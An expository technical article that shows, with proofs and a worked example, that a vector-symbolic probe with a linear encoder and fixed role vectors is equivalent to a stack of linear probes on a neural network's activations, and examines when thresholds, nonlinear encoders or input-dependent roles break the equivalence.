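# Whether a vector-symbolic probe with fixed role vectors is more than a set of linear probes

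## What VSA probes and per-role linear probes are

A probe is a small model trained to read some property of an input from a neural network's internal numbers. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at a given point, such as whether a language model that has just processed a sentence still represents which word was the subject. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the internal numbers by a matrix of learned weights. A vector-symbolic probe also uses methods from an older line of research, in which long vectors represent symbols and simple arithmetic on those vectors builds structures such as "the subject is *dog*". Whether these methods add anything beyond a matrix of weights is partly a question of algebra and partly one of experiment.

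### One linear probe per role

A transformer language model splits the sentence "The dog chased the cat" into tokens and, at every layer and token position, computes an activation $h$, which is a vector of $d$ numbers. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the activation at the last word, in some middle layer, encodes who did what to whom. The sentence has $m = 3$ roles (subject, verb and object), and the word in each role is called its filler. The analyst has a list of $K$ possible fillers, say 1,000 words.

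The direct approach is one classifier for each slot. The classifier for role $j$ computes

$$W_j h + b_j,$$

where $W_j$ has $K$ rows and $d$ columns and $b_j$ is a list of $K$ constants. The result is one score per word, and the word with the highest score is the classifier's answer. To train it, the analyst collects activations from many sentences whose subjects, verbs and objects are known, turns the scores into probabilities, and adjusts the weights until the right word gets a high probability. Placing $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ on top of one another gives a single matrix $W$ with $mK$ = 3,000 rows, the stack of linear probes. Each row is a direction in the space of activations that belongs to one pair, such as (subject, *dog*).

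Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each layer of a network contributes. The board game Othello is a cleaner case than English sentences. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained only on the move lists of 20 million Othello games. The roles are the 64 squares of the board, and the fillers are the three things a square can hold: nothing, a piece of the player to move, or a piece of the opponent. With $d$ = 512, one linear probe per square makes 192 directions and 98,304 weights, and these probes predict the contents of the squares with 99% accuracy.

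High probe accuracy shows that a linear readout can recover the information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore classes probing results as correlational and fairly coarse, weaker than causal claims about the network's computation. Vector-symbolic probes have the same limitation.

### Roles, fillers and binding

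A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) represents every symbol as a hypervector, a list of $D$ numbers. *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* (2025) puts the usual length at 1,000 or more. One codebook contains the role vectors $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and another contains the filler vectors $f_1, \dots, f_K$. In the classical setting, these vectors are randomly generated rather than trained.

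Adding the vectors for *dog*, *chased* and *cat* produces a hypervector that resembles all three, which is enough to represent a set of words. It is not enough for a sentence, because "The cat chased the dog" has exactly the same sum. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, trace the invention of binding to this loss of arrangement, which the literature calls the superposition catastrophe. Binding, written $\circ$, joins a role vector to a filler vector and, in most schemes, gives a result that resembles neither. Adding up the bound pairs is bundling:

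$$z = r_{\text{subj}} \circ f_{\text{dog}} + r_{\text{verb}} \circ f_{\text{chased}} + r_{\text{obj}} \circ f_{\text{cat}}.$$

Swapping *dog* and *cat* now changes the sum. To find the subject, we unbind $z$ with $r_{\text{subj}}$, which gives $f_{\text{dog}}$ plus leftovers from the other two pairs. Because of these leftovers, a final step called cleanup compares the result with every vector in the filler codebook and returns the closest.

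### Three ways to bind

Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute scheme (MAP, 1998) exists in several variants. In the one most common today, all vectors consist of +1s and −1s, and binding multiplies them element by element:

$$(r \circ f)_i = r_i f_i.$$

Unbinding is the same operation as binding, because every $r_i^2$ equals 1. For example, with $D = 4$, binding $r = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ to $f = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ gives $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, and multiplying that by $r$ again gives $f$.

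Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations (HRR), from the early 1990s, use real-valued vectors whose entries come from a normal distribution with variance $1/D$. Binding is circular convolution,

$$(r \circ f)_i = \sum_{k=0}^{D-1} r_k \, f_{(i-k) \bmod D},$$

and unbinding is circular correlation, which runs the index the other way: $\sum_k r_k z_{(k+i) \bmod D}$. Even for a single bound pair this returns only an approximation of the filler. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, explain that an exact inverse exists but copes worse with noise.

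The oldest of these bindings is the outer product, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for his tensor product representations (TPRs). Binding a role vector of length $d_r$ to a filler vector of length $d_f$ gives a matrix with $d_r$ rows and $d_f$ columns,

$$r \circ f = r f^\top,$$

and a whole structure is the sum of such matrices, $B$. Multiplying by the role vector, $r_j^\top B$, returns the filler exactly if the role vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. If they are merely linearly independent, exact recovery is still possible with a second set of vectors, which one gets by inverting the matrix of role vectors. The price is size. Two vectors of length 1,000 make a matrix with a million entries, and binding that to a third vector makes a billion.

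MAP and HRR both compress the outer product $rf^\top$. MAP uses element-wise multiplication, which keeps only the matrix's diagonal, and HRR uses circular convolution, which sums the matrix along its wrapped-around diagonals. Both operations, like the outer product itself, are therefore linear in either the role or the filler when the other is fixed. Alam, Oberle and colleagues (2024), in *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture*, remark that every popular VSA they know of has this property, for both binding and unbinding.

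### Why long random vectors hardly interfere

Cleanup works because random vectors of great length are nearly perpendicular to one another. For vectors of +1s and −1s the reason takes a few lines. The cosine between $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i b_i.$$

Each product $a_i b_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of $D$ independent products has variance $D$, and dividing it by $D$ gives a cosine with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{D}$. For $D$ = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

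*Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) reports pairwise cosines of 0 ± 0.02 for a codebook of 2,996 concepts at this length, which agrees with the normal approximation. That range describes typical pairs. Among the codebook's roughly 4.5 million pairs, the same approximation puts the largest cosine near 0.08, which is still small. At most $D$ vectors can be exactly orthogonal in $D$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with $D$, so a VSA can have far more symbols than dimensions.

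With MAP binding, we score each candidate subject of the sentence about the dog by unbinding $z$ with $r_{\text{subj}}$, taking the dot product with the candidate's filler vector, and dividing by $D$. The score of *dog* is 1 plus noise from the two other pairs, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/D} \approx 0.022$. A wrong word's score is only noise, with standard deviation $\sqrt{3/D} \approx 0.027$, so the highest of a thousand wrong words should score near 0.09, far below *dog*. This noise, called crosstalk, grows with the square root of the number of pairs in the bundle.

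Near-orthogonality matters so much because the vectors are random, but codes learned from data can have far fewer dimensions. Lee and colleagues reach 99% on the Othello board with two-dimensional filler vectors, even though three vectors in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

### From activation to scores

So far the hypervector $z$ came from a known sentence. A VSA probe has to get it from an activation. It runs in four steps:

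1. Read the activation $h$ from the network.
2. Map it to a hypervector with a learned encoder $A$. If the encoder is linear, this is the product $Ah$, with $A$ a matrix of $D$ rows and $d$ columns.
3. Unbind $Ah$ with the role vector $r_j$.
4. Take the dot product of the result with every filler vector $f_k$. This gives $K$ scores for role $j$, and the highest names the filler.

The analyst can train the encoder to reproduce the hypervector that the correct role-filler pairs would give, or train the final scores directly, as in any classifier. Bronzini and colleagues trained the encoder to reproduce the hypervector for language models, using a nonlinear network as the encoder. Lee and colleagues trained the final scores directly in their TPR probe, which is linear in step 2. A learned map turns $h$ into a matrix $B$, and the score for square $s$ and content $c$ is $r_s^\top B f_c$. Flattening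 $B$ gives a hypervector with $D = d_r d_f$.

Their role and filler vectors are also learned, yet they are still fixed, meaning that they are the same for every input once training is over. Random and trained codebooks are both fixed in this sense, but a role vector that another part of the probe computes from each activation is not.

Steps 3 and 4 together assign a score to each pair of role and filler. With fixed vectors, that score is the dot product of $Ah$ with one particular list of $D$ numbers, the code of the pair. The pair-code matrix $G$ holds these codes as its $mK$ rows. Four objects then describe both kinds of probe. Their sizes, for the sentence example (with $d$ = 512 and $D$ = 4,096) and for a TPR probe on Othello with $d_r$ = 52 and $d_f$ = 2, are:

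| Symbol | What it is | Size | Sentence example | Othello TPR probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | activation | $d$ | 512 | 512 |
| $A$ | encoder | $D \times d$ | 4,096 × 512 | 104 × 512 |
| $G$ | pair-code matrix | $mK \times D$ | 3,000 × 4,096 | 192 × 104 |
| $W$ | stack of linear probes | $mK \times d$ | 3,000 × 512 | 192 × 512 |

Both probes end with the same nonlinear step, picking the highest score, so any difference between them must be in the scores. When $A$ is linear and the role vectors are fixed, is the four-step pipeline a different kind of probe, or another way of writing $m$ linear probes?

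The choice of roles lies outside this question. It is a hypothesis about the network, and it can be wrong in either kind of probe. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this choice can matter. The paper uses a Tensor Product Decomposition Network (TPDN), which works in the opposite direction from a probe, taking a list of role-filler pairs and predicting the activation. The networks it studies read a sequence of digits one at a time and then reproduced it. McCoy and colleagues replaced the network's own encoding with the predicted one and tested whether the decoder still produced the right digits. Accuracy was 0.87 with roles that count positions from the left, 0.11 with roles that count from the right, and above 0.99 with roles that combine both counts.

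### Three things that "reduces to linear probes" can mean

The claim that a VSA probe reduces to a set of linear probes can mean three things. The weakest is that, for every encoder and every pair of codebooks, linear probes with some weight matrix $W$ give the same scores as the VSA probe on all activations. The proof is algebraic and needs no data or training. The converse does not follow, because a VSA probe with few dimensions may be unable to match some choices of $W$.

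Two probes that can compute the same functions may not learn the same one from a finite set of examples. Which one training picks depends on the number of free parameters, how they are tied together and the loss function. The Othello TPR probe in the table has 56,582 parameters, under 58% of the linear probes' 98,304, because all 64 squares share one encoder and one set of filler vectors. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports held-out accuracies of 0.9920 for the TPR probe and 0.9937 for the linear probes on an OthelloGPT model, under a single protocol. These accuracies are close, but the TPR probe got about a quarter more squares wrong, so the two had not learned quite the same function.

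The third claim is that both probes provide the same evidence about the network. Even a linear probe's accuracy needs careful interpretation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares per-square linear probes on OthelloGPT's activations with linear probes given only where players had placed discs, not which discs later flipped. When squares were labelled black, white or empty, accuracy was 0.745 from the activations and 0.768 from the placements, so the activation probe had found nothing that the placements did not already supply. When squares were labelled mine, theirs or empty, relative to the player whose turn it was, accuracy was 0.986 from the activations and 0.808 from the placements, so the activation probe had found information that the placements did not supply. Both conclusions would also apply to a VSA probe with identical scores.

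A VSA probe would add role vectors and filler vectors that an analyst can inspect, but these are not necessarily components of the network itself. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, argues on conceptual grounds that transformers carry out an approximate form of binding and unbinding. A successful VSA probe would not by itself confirm this. Lee and colleagues decline to claim from their own probe that OthelloGPT computes tensor products. That caution seems right on the algebra alone, because if a stack of linear probes yields the same scores, we would expect the same accuracy from a network that gives each role-filler pair an unrelated direction of its own.

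## How to rewrite a fixed-role VSA probe as linear probes

With a linear encoder and fixed role vectors, the four-step pipeline is another way of writing $m$ linear probes. The proof uses the fact that unbinding with a fixed role is linear in the hypervector. Unbinding a sum gives the sum of the unbound parts, and doubling the hypervector doubles the result. Every linear operation on a list of $D$ numbers is multiplication by some matrix, so for each role $j$ there is a matrix $U_j$ such that unbinding any hypervector $z$ with $r_j$ gives $U_j z$. $U_j$ depends only on the role vector, so if $r_j$ is the same for every input, $U_j$ is too.

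### The unbinding matrices

In MAP, $U_j$ is the diagonal matrix with $r_j$ on its diagonal, because multiplying $z$ by this matrix is the same as multiplying $z$ element by element with $r_j$. For $r_j = (1,-1,1,-1)$, $U_j$ flips the signs of the second and fourth entries of $z$.

For HRR, the matrix is circulant, which means that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Circular correlation with $r = (r_0, r_1, r_2, r_3)$ is multiplication by

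$$U = \begin{pmatrix} r_0 & r_1 & r_2 & r_3 \\ r_3 & r_0 & r_1 & r_2 \\ r_2 & r_3 & r_0 & r_1 \\ r_1 & r_2 & r_3 & r_0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The transpose of this matrix performs the binding. The matrix is unitary, and correlation therefore undoes convolution exactly, if and only if every coefficient of the vector's Fourier transform has magnitude 1. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) uses the same matrix form, which it credits to Plate, but incorrectly states that the matrix is unitary whenever the vector has length 1. With $D = 2$, the vector $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ has length 1, but both rows of its circulant matrix are identical, so the binding cannot be undone. The reduction still holds, because a matrix that unbinds imperfectly is still a fixed matrix.

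For a TPR, unbinding contracts the matrix $B$ with an unbinding vector $u_j$. Contracting here means taking a weighted sum of the rows of $B$, with the entries of $u_j$ as weights. If we flatten $B$ row by row into a hypervector, the unbinding matrix is

$$U_j = u_j^\top \otimes I = \begin{pmatrix} u_{j1} I & u_{j2} I & \cdots & u_{j d_r} I \end{pmatrix},$$

a row of blocks, each of them a multiple of the $d_f \times d_f$ identity matrix. It is wide rather than square. In the Othello probe with $d_r = 52$ and $d_f = 2$, it has 2 rows and 104 columns.

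The unbinding vector $u_j$ can be the role vector itself, as in the probe of Lee and colleagues, or a vector chosen so that $u_j \cdot r_i$ equals 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. For the non-orthogonal roles $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the second option gives $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) computes such vectors with a regularized pseudoinverse (an approximate matrix inverse that damps unstable directions), because gradient descent finds only noisy role vectors. It computes them once, after training, so $U_j$ is again the same for every input.

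| Binding | $U_j$ | Pair code $U_j^\top f_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | diagonal, with $r_j$ on the diagonal | $r_j \circ f_k$ |
| HRR, unbinding by correlation | circulant | $r_j \circ f_k$ |
| Permutation $P_j$ | $P_j^\top$ | $P_j f_k$ |
| Orthogonal matrix $M_j$ | $M_j^\top$ | $M_j f_k$ |
| HLB | diagonal, with $1/r_{ji}$ on the diagonal | $f_k$ divided by $r_j$, element by element |
| TPR | $u_j^\top \otimes I$ | $u_j f_k^\top$, flattened |

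HLB, the Hadamard-derived binding that Alam and colleagues propose, binds by element-wise multiplication and unbinds by element-wise division. With the role vector fixed, unbinding is linear in $z$, so it does not matter that division is not linear in the role vector. For the same reason, it does not matter whether a binding is self-inverse or needs a separate unbinding operation, a distinction Schlegel and colleagues make in their taxonomy.

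The type of matrix also seems to have little effect on how accurately a classical VSA retrieves its contents. Frady and colleagues stored sequences of symbols from a 27-letter alphabet using permutations, circulant matrices and random orthogonal matrices. For long sequences, a single formula predicted the accuracy in all these cases, and the only property of the memory it used was the ratio of dimensions to stored items. Accuracy does differ between some implementations, though. When Alam and colleagues bundled up to 25 pairs drawn from a pool of 1,000 random vectors, MAP retrieved less accurately than HLB.

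### From unbinding to $W = GA$

Let the encoder produce $Ah + b$, where $b$ is a constant list of $D$ numbers. The score of filler $k$ in role $j$ is then

$$s_{jk}(h) = f_k^\top U_j (Ah + b) = (A^\top U_j^\top f_k)^\top h + f_k^\top U_j b.$$

The vector $A^\top U_j^\top f_k$ has $d$ entries, one for each entry of the activation, and is the same for every input. Lee and colleagues compute this vector for their TPR probe and call it the effective linear probe. The second term is a constant, so the vector and this constant together form one row of a linear probe.

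The part of this expression that does not involve the encoder, $U_j^\top f_k$, is the pair code, one row of $G$. All the scores together are therefore

$$G(Ah + b) = (GA)h + Gb.$$

So the stack of linear probes is $W = GA$, with constants $Gb$. This holds even if the codes are not random, orthogonal or long, but a given $W$ may not factor into such a product.

For MAP and for HRR with correlation, the pair code is the bound pair $r_j \circ f_k$. Unbinding with the subject role and comparing the result with *dog* therefore gives the same number as comparing the hypervector directly with the code for "the subject is *dog*". Although the probe unbinds first and compares second, its scores are the same as those from comparing the hypervector with $mK$ stored templates.

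Published work already contains versions of this identity. Zhang and McCoy derive a linear probe in the same way from a tensor product encoder, a model that predicts activations from role-filler pairs. They use a pseudoinverse of the encoder's output matrix in place of $A$. Frady and colleagues read each symbol out of a memory with one dot product against a column of a fixed decoding matrix. Their memory is already a hypervector, so they need no encoder. They also compare the VSA decoding matrix with one fitted by least-squares regression. Both readouts are linear, but the fitted one has less crosstalk when the number of stored items times the size of the alphabet is not much larger than the number of dimensions. Decoding a memory with the same random codes used to build it therefore does not guarantee the best linear readout.

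Whether multiplying out saves computation depends on the probe's dimensions. For the sentence probe with $d$ = 512, $D$ = 4,096 and 3,000 pairs, going through the hypervector takes about 14.4 million multiplications per activation, most of them in the comparisons with filler vectors. Using $W$ takes about 1.5 million. For the Othello TPR probe, using $W$ takes more multiplications than going through the matrix $B$, 98,304 compared with 60,288.

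### A worked example

An example with $D = 4$ is small enough to check by hand. Take MAP binding, two roles and two fillers:

$$r_{\text{subj}} = (1,1,1,1), \quad r_{\text{obj}} = (1,-1,1,-1), \quad f_{\text{dog}} = (1,1,1,1), \quad f_{\text{cat}} = (1,1,-1,-1).$$

Multiplying each role by each filler, element by element, gives the four pair codes. As the rows of $G$, in the order subject-dog, subject-cat, object-dog, object-cat, they are

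$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Any two rows have dot product 0, so the codes cause no crosstalk. Let the activation have three entries, and choose an encoder without a constant:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Ah = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

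The VSA probe first unbinds with the subject role, which consists of ones and so leaves $(4,1,0,1)$ unchanged. The dot product with *dog* is $4+1+0+1 = 6$, and with *cat* it is $4+1-0-1 = 4$. Unbinding with the object role gives $(4,-1,0,-1)$, whose dot products are $4-1+0-1 = 2$ with *dog* and $4-1-0+1 = 4$ with *cat*. The probe therefore identifies the dog as the subject and the cat as the object.

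The linear route multiplies the matrices first, before it has seen any activation:

$$W = GA = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wh = \begin{pmatrix} 4+4-2 \\ 4 \\ 2 \\ 2+2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 4 \\ 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores are the same four numbers. The matrix $W$ also shows the plane in the three-dimensional activation space that separates *dog* from *cat* for each role, which is hard to see in the hypervector. The row for subject-dog minus the row for subject-cat is $(4, 0, 2)$, so *dog* scores higher for the subject role exactly when $2h_1 + h_3 > 0$. For the object role, the *cat* row minus the *dog* row is $(0, 0, -2)$, so *cat* scores higher exactly when $h_3$ is negative.

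The score of 4 for subject-cat comes from the encoder's output, not from crosstalk, because the codes are orthogonal. A clean bundle of subject-dog and object-cat would be $(2,0,0,2)$, with scores 4, 0, 0 and 4. The encoder produced $(4,1,0,1)$, which contains some of the subject-cat code. In a real probe, an analyst who sees a strong runner-up would have to distinguish these two causes, because longer hypervectors can reduce crosstalk but will not correct an encoder that puts the wrong pairs into the code.

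### Cleanup, cosine and thresholds

VSA descriptions usually end with a cleanup by cosine similarity, and cosine is not a linear function. The cosine between filler $k$ and the unbound vector $v = U_j(Ah+b)$ is

$$\frac{f_k^\top v}{\|f_k\| \, \|v\|}.$$

The length of $v$ is the same for every candidate filler, so dividing by it does not change their order. Dividing by $\|f_k\|$ does not change the order either if all filler vectors have equal length, as they do when their entries are +1 and −1. In the example, $v$ has length $\sqrt{18}$ for the subject role and the fillers have length 2, so the scores of 6 for *dog* and 4 for *cat* become cosines of 0.71 and 0.47, and *dog* still ranks first.

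If the filler vectors have unequal lengths, the filler with the highest cosine can differ from the one with the highest dot product. But we can divide each filler vector by its length in advance, and the highest cosine becomes the highest dot product with the rescaled fillers. Cleanup by Euclidean distance also reduces to a linear probe, since minimizing $\|v - f_k\|^2$ is the same as maximizing $f_k^\top v - \tfrac12\|f_k\|^2$, which only changes the constants. In all these cases the result is a linear classifier, provided that no later step uses the selected filler.

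A fixed cosine threshold is a different matter. Suppose that the probe reports a filler only if its cosine exceeds some positive value $\tau$. Without a constant in the encoder, the condition is

$$w_{jk}^\top h > \tau \, \|f_k\| \, \|U_j A h\|,$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the effective linear probe. The right-hand side depends on the activation through a length, which is the square root of a quadratic expression. The boundary is therefore generally a curved cone. Take the activation $h' = (1,3,-2)$ in the example. Its hypervector is $(5,1,-1,1)$, and its subject-dog score is 6, exactly as for $h$. But its hypervector is longer, and the cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.57. A threshold of 0.6 accepts *dog* as the subject for $h$ and rejects it for $h'$, and no cutoff on the linear score can do that.

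The threshold departs from linear probes only by using the length of the unbound vector, which is one number per role, shared by all the fillers. If every $U_j$ preserves length, as in MAP with entries of +1 and −1, this number is the same for every role.

Bronzini and colleagues set such a threshold at 0.1. With random vectors of length 4,096, this is more than six standard deviations above the typical cosine of an unrelated filler, so false detections should be rare. The threshold also lets the probe return no concept, which happened in 12.2% of cases on average across six language models, from 6.9% for Llama 3.1 to 21.9% for GPT-2. Bronzini and colleagues interpret GPT-2's rate as a sign of limited understanding of the analogies it had to complete.

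A filler that is present can also have a low cosine, and so miss a fixed threshold, because the hypervector bundles many pairs. Alam and colleagues prove for HLB that the cosine between a retrieved vector and the correct one is about $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ when the bundle has $\rho$ pairs. This gives 0.71 for two pairs, 0.125 for the 64 squares of an Othello board, and 0.1 for a hundred pairs. This effect is unlikely to explain the empty results of Bronzini and colleagues, whose training targets bundle only two pairs, but an analyst would have to rule it out for larger structures.

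Alam and colleagues suggest multiplying the cosine by $\sqrt{\rho}$, with $\rho$ estimated from the length of the bundle if it is unknown. For MAP vectors of +1s and −1s, the matching estimate is $\|z\|^2/D$, and the corrected cosine becomes

$$\frac{f_k^\top U_j z}{\sqrt{D}\,\|z\|} \cdot \frac{\|z\|}{\sqrt{D}} = \frac{f_k^\top U_j z}{D}.$$

The lengths cancel, leaving the ordinary dot-product score. In this case, correcting for crowding removes exactly the part of the threshold that a linear probe could not reproduce.

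An analyst who only needs the probe to be able to answer "none" can use raw scores instead of cosines. Frady and colleagues reject an item when no raw score reaches a threshold $\theta$. This is equivalent to adding a class to the linear probe with zero weights and the constant $\theta$. The probe picks this class whenever every real filler scores below $\theta$.

### Nested unbinding

Some structures have roles inside roles. In a binary tree, every node has a left and a right child, and a VSA can encode the whole tree with just two role operators by binding the left subtree to one, binding the right subtree to the other, and adding the filler at the root. Let $U_L$ and $U_R$ be the two unbinding matrices. To reach the left child of the right child, we unbind with the right role first and then with the left role:

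$$s_k(h) = f_k^\top U_L U_R (Ah + b).$$

A product of fixed matrices is a fixed matrix, so the score is still linear, with effective direction $A^\top U_R^\top U_L^\top f_k$. Longer paths only add factors to the product. The memory model of Frady and colleagues is a simple case with one operator, where reading the symbol from $K$ steps back uses the $K$-th power of one fixed matrix. With two operators, there are 2 positions at depth one, 4 at depth two, and so on up to 32 at depth five, for a total of 62. Each position has its own linear probe, so with 1,000 fillers $W$ has 62,000 rows.

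The 62 probes are distinct only if the order of the operators matters. Diagonal matrices commute, so if MAP uses only element-wise binding, the left child of the right child and the right child of the left child get the same probe. If the entries are +1 and −1, each matrix is also its own inverse, so the left child of the left child gets the same probe as the root, and the 62 paths share only 4 matrices. Circulant matrices also commute, so HRR has at most 20 distinct matrices. Two random permutations of a long vector almost never commute, and permutation is already one of MAP's three operations, so it is the natural choice for trees.

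TPRs avoid the collision by giving every path its own role vector. *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (2023) uses orthonormal vectors such as $r_{011}$ for the node reached by going left, right and right again, and builds matrices that extract a subtree. *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024) writes the matrix for the right subtree as

$$D_1 = I \otimes \sum_x r_x r_{1x}^\top.$$

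For each path $x$, the matrix $D_1$ takes whatever is bound to position $1x$ and binds it to position $x$, which moves the right subtree up to the root. The matrix $D_0$ does the same for the left subtree. Their product is $D_0 D_1 = I \otimes \sum_x r_x r_{10x}^\top$, so applying both matrices and reading the root is the same as unbinding the original tree once with $r_{10}$. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) later replaced these matrices with indexing and bit-shifts, which saves memory and time but still extracts a subtree linearly.

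A deep readout can be inaccurate even though it is linear. Alam and colleagues bound a vector to up to 25 others in succession, then tried to recover the vector from each earlier stage. For HRR and the variant of MAP with continuous entries, the similarity to the correct vector declined as the number of bindings grew. HLB kept the similarity at 1, but its matrices are diagonal, so it cannot distinguish the order of left and right.

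The product of the matrices must also stay fixed across inputs. If the probe cleans up the subtree between the first and second unbinding, it adds a nonlinear step between the matrices, and no single $W$ reproduces the result. *Trees in the Real Field* (2018), which also reads nodes through products of a left and a right matrix, gives two small mirror-image example trees that have the same state vector and differ only in their matrices. A probe that applied the same two matrices to both state vectors could not tell the trees apart.

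## How to check whether a given probe meets the conditions

The identity $W = GA$ depends on four conditions: the encoder is linear, its output reaches the unbinding step unchanged, the role vectors do not depend on the input, and decoding takes a single pass. An analyst can check them in that order, which roughly follows an activation's path through the probe. When a condition fails, part of the reduction usually still holds.

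A numerical test can catch failures that are easy to miss in the code. Take two activations $h$ and $h'$ from unrelated inputs and compare

$$s_{jk}\!\left(\tfrac{h+h'}{2}\right) \quad\text{with}\quad \tfrac12\big(s_{jk}(h)+s_{jk}(h')\big).$$

If the score is a linear function plus a constant, the two numbers agree up to rounding error. The test has to use raw scores, before any softmax or division by a length. One clear disagreement proves that the reduction does not hold as it stands, while agreement on a few hundred pairs is strong evidence that it does, at least where real activations lie.

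### A probe that passes

The probe in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025) meets all four conditions. It reads arithmetic questions, such as "What is 842 mod 910?", from the last token's activation at layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B. A linear encoder maps the 4,096-dimensional activation to an HRR hypervector, in which each digit is bound to a vector for its place (ones, tens or hundreds), each three-digit number to a vector marking it as the first or second, and the operation to a vector for the problem type. To read the hundreds digit of the second number, the probe unbinds with the vector for "second number" and then with the vector for "hundreds". Both vectors are the same for every question, so the nested query is linear.

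$W$ has 68 rows, ten for each of the six digits and one for each of the eight problem types. At layer 17 the probe misread 1.5% of hundreds digits, 2.0% of tens digits and 1.0% of ones digits. Its rule for unfamiliar problems also fits the reduction to linear probes, because the system intervenes on the language model only if the dot product for some problem type reaches 0.8, which is a threshold on a raw linear score.

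After the probe reads the digits, a Python function computes the answer and a decoder writes it back into the model. This raised accuracy on multiplication modulo 1,000 from 0% to 97.5%. However, 68 linear-probe rows would have given the Python function the same digits.

### Is the encoder linear?

If the encoder is a network with hidden layers, the hypervector is some nonlinear function $\phi(h)$, and the score of a pair is $g_{jk}^\top \phi(h)$, where $g_{jk}$ is the pair's code. All $mK$ scores are then linear readouts of one shared set of nonlinear features. The VSA half of the probe still reduces. Suppose the network ends in a linear layer, so that $\phi(h) = L\psi(h) + b$. Then

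$$G\phi(h) = (GL)\,\psi(h) + Gb,$$

which is an ordinary classifier network with hidden layers $\psi$ and output weights $GL$. What no longer exists is a single direction in activation space for each pair.

The check should also cover preprocessing. Subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing each entry by its standard deviation over the dataset are fixed operations, so $A$ and $b$ can absorb them. Layer normalization instead divides each activation by that activation's own standard deviation. If nothing in the probe adds a constant, this only multiplies all scores for that activation by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order. Otherwise, the probe is linear in the normalized activation, and a fair linear baseline should also take the normalized activation as input.

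A nonlinear encoder also changes what a good result means. Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, compared a linear encoder with a transformer encoder on the digit task. The linear encoder did best around layers 17 and 19, with 0.5 wrong digits out of 3 on average. The transformer encoder did best around layers 1 and 2, with 0.05 wrong digits out of 3. (The earlier error rates for the linear encoder add up to only 0.045 wrong digits out of 3, so the thesis must have used a different setup.)

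Dhanraj and Eliasmith say the linear encoder does poorly at early layers because attention has not yet combined information from the whole problem. An encoder that succeeds at layer 1 has probably combined some of that information itself. It extracts digits better, but its accuracy is weaker evidence that the language model has already assembled them.

### Does a sign or tanh come before unbinding?

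Some probes have a linear encoder but round its output to +1s and −1s, because the codebook consists of such vectors. The score becomes

$$s_{jk}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} g_{jk,i}\, \operatorname{sign}(a_i^\top h + b_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th row of the encoder. This is a network with one hidden layer of $D$ threshold units. In the worked example with $D = 4$, the activation $(1,2,1)$ has the hypervector $(4,3,2,1)$, and the four linear scores are 10, 4, 2 and 0. After the sign function the hypervector is $(1,1,1,1)$ and the scores are 4, 0, 0 and 0. Doubling the activation doubles the linear scores and leaves the others as they were.

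The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth version of the sign function that barely changes small inputs but shrinks large ones. It maps 0.3 to 0.291, a change of 3%, but it maps 2 to 0.964. An analyst should therefore plot the encoder's outputs before the tanh. If nearly all of them are close to zero, the probe is close to linear, and dropping the tanh should hardly change its answers. Training towards targets of +1 and −1 pushes these outputs away from zero, which makes the probe less linear.

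If the role vectors consist of +1s and −1s, applying the tanh just before or just after MAP unbinding gives the same result, since $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$. With HRR the order matters, because unbinding mixes the entries. In either case the scores are still linear readouts of the $D$ transformed entries, as with any nonlinear encoder.

### Where do the role vectors come from?

So far the role vectors were the same for every input. A probe can also take its unbinding vector, or key, from outside the activation. For example, an analyst who knows that a prompt mentions Mexico can unbind with the vector for *Mexico* and see which concept comes out. For each key $x$ the score is

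$$s_k(h; x) = f_k^\top U_x (Ah + b),$$

which is still linear in $h$. The result is one linear probe per key, and the text of the prompt determines which one applies. The midpoint test works here if the key stays the same for all three scores.

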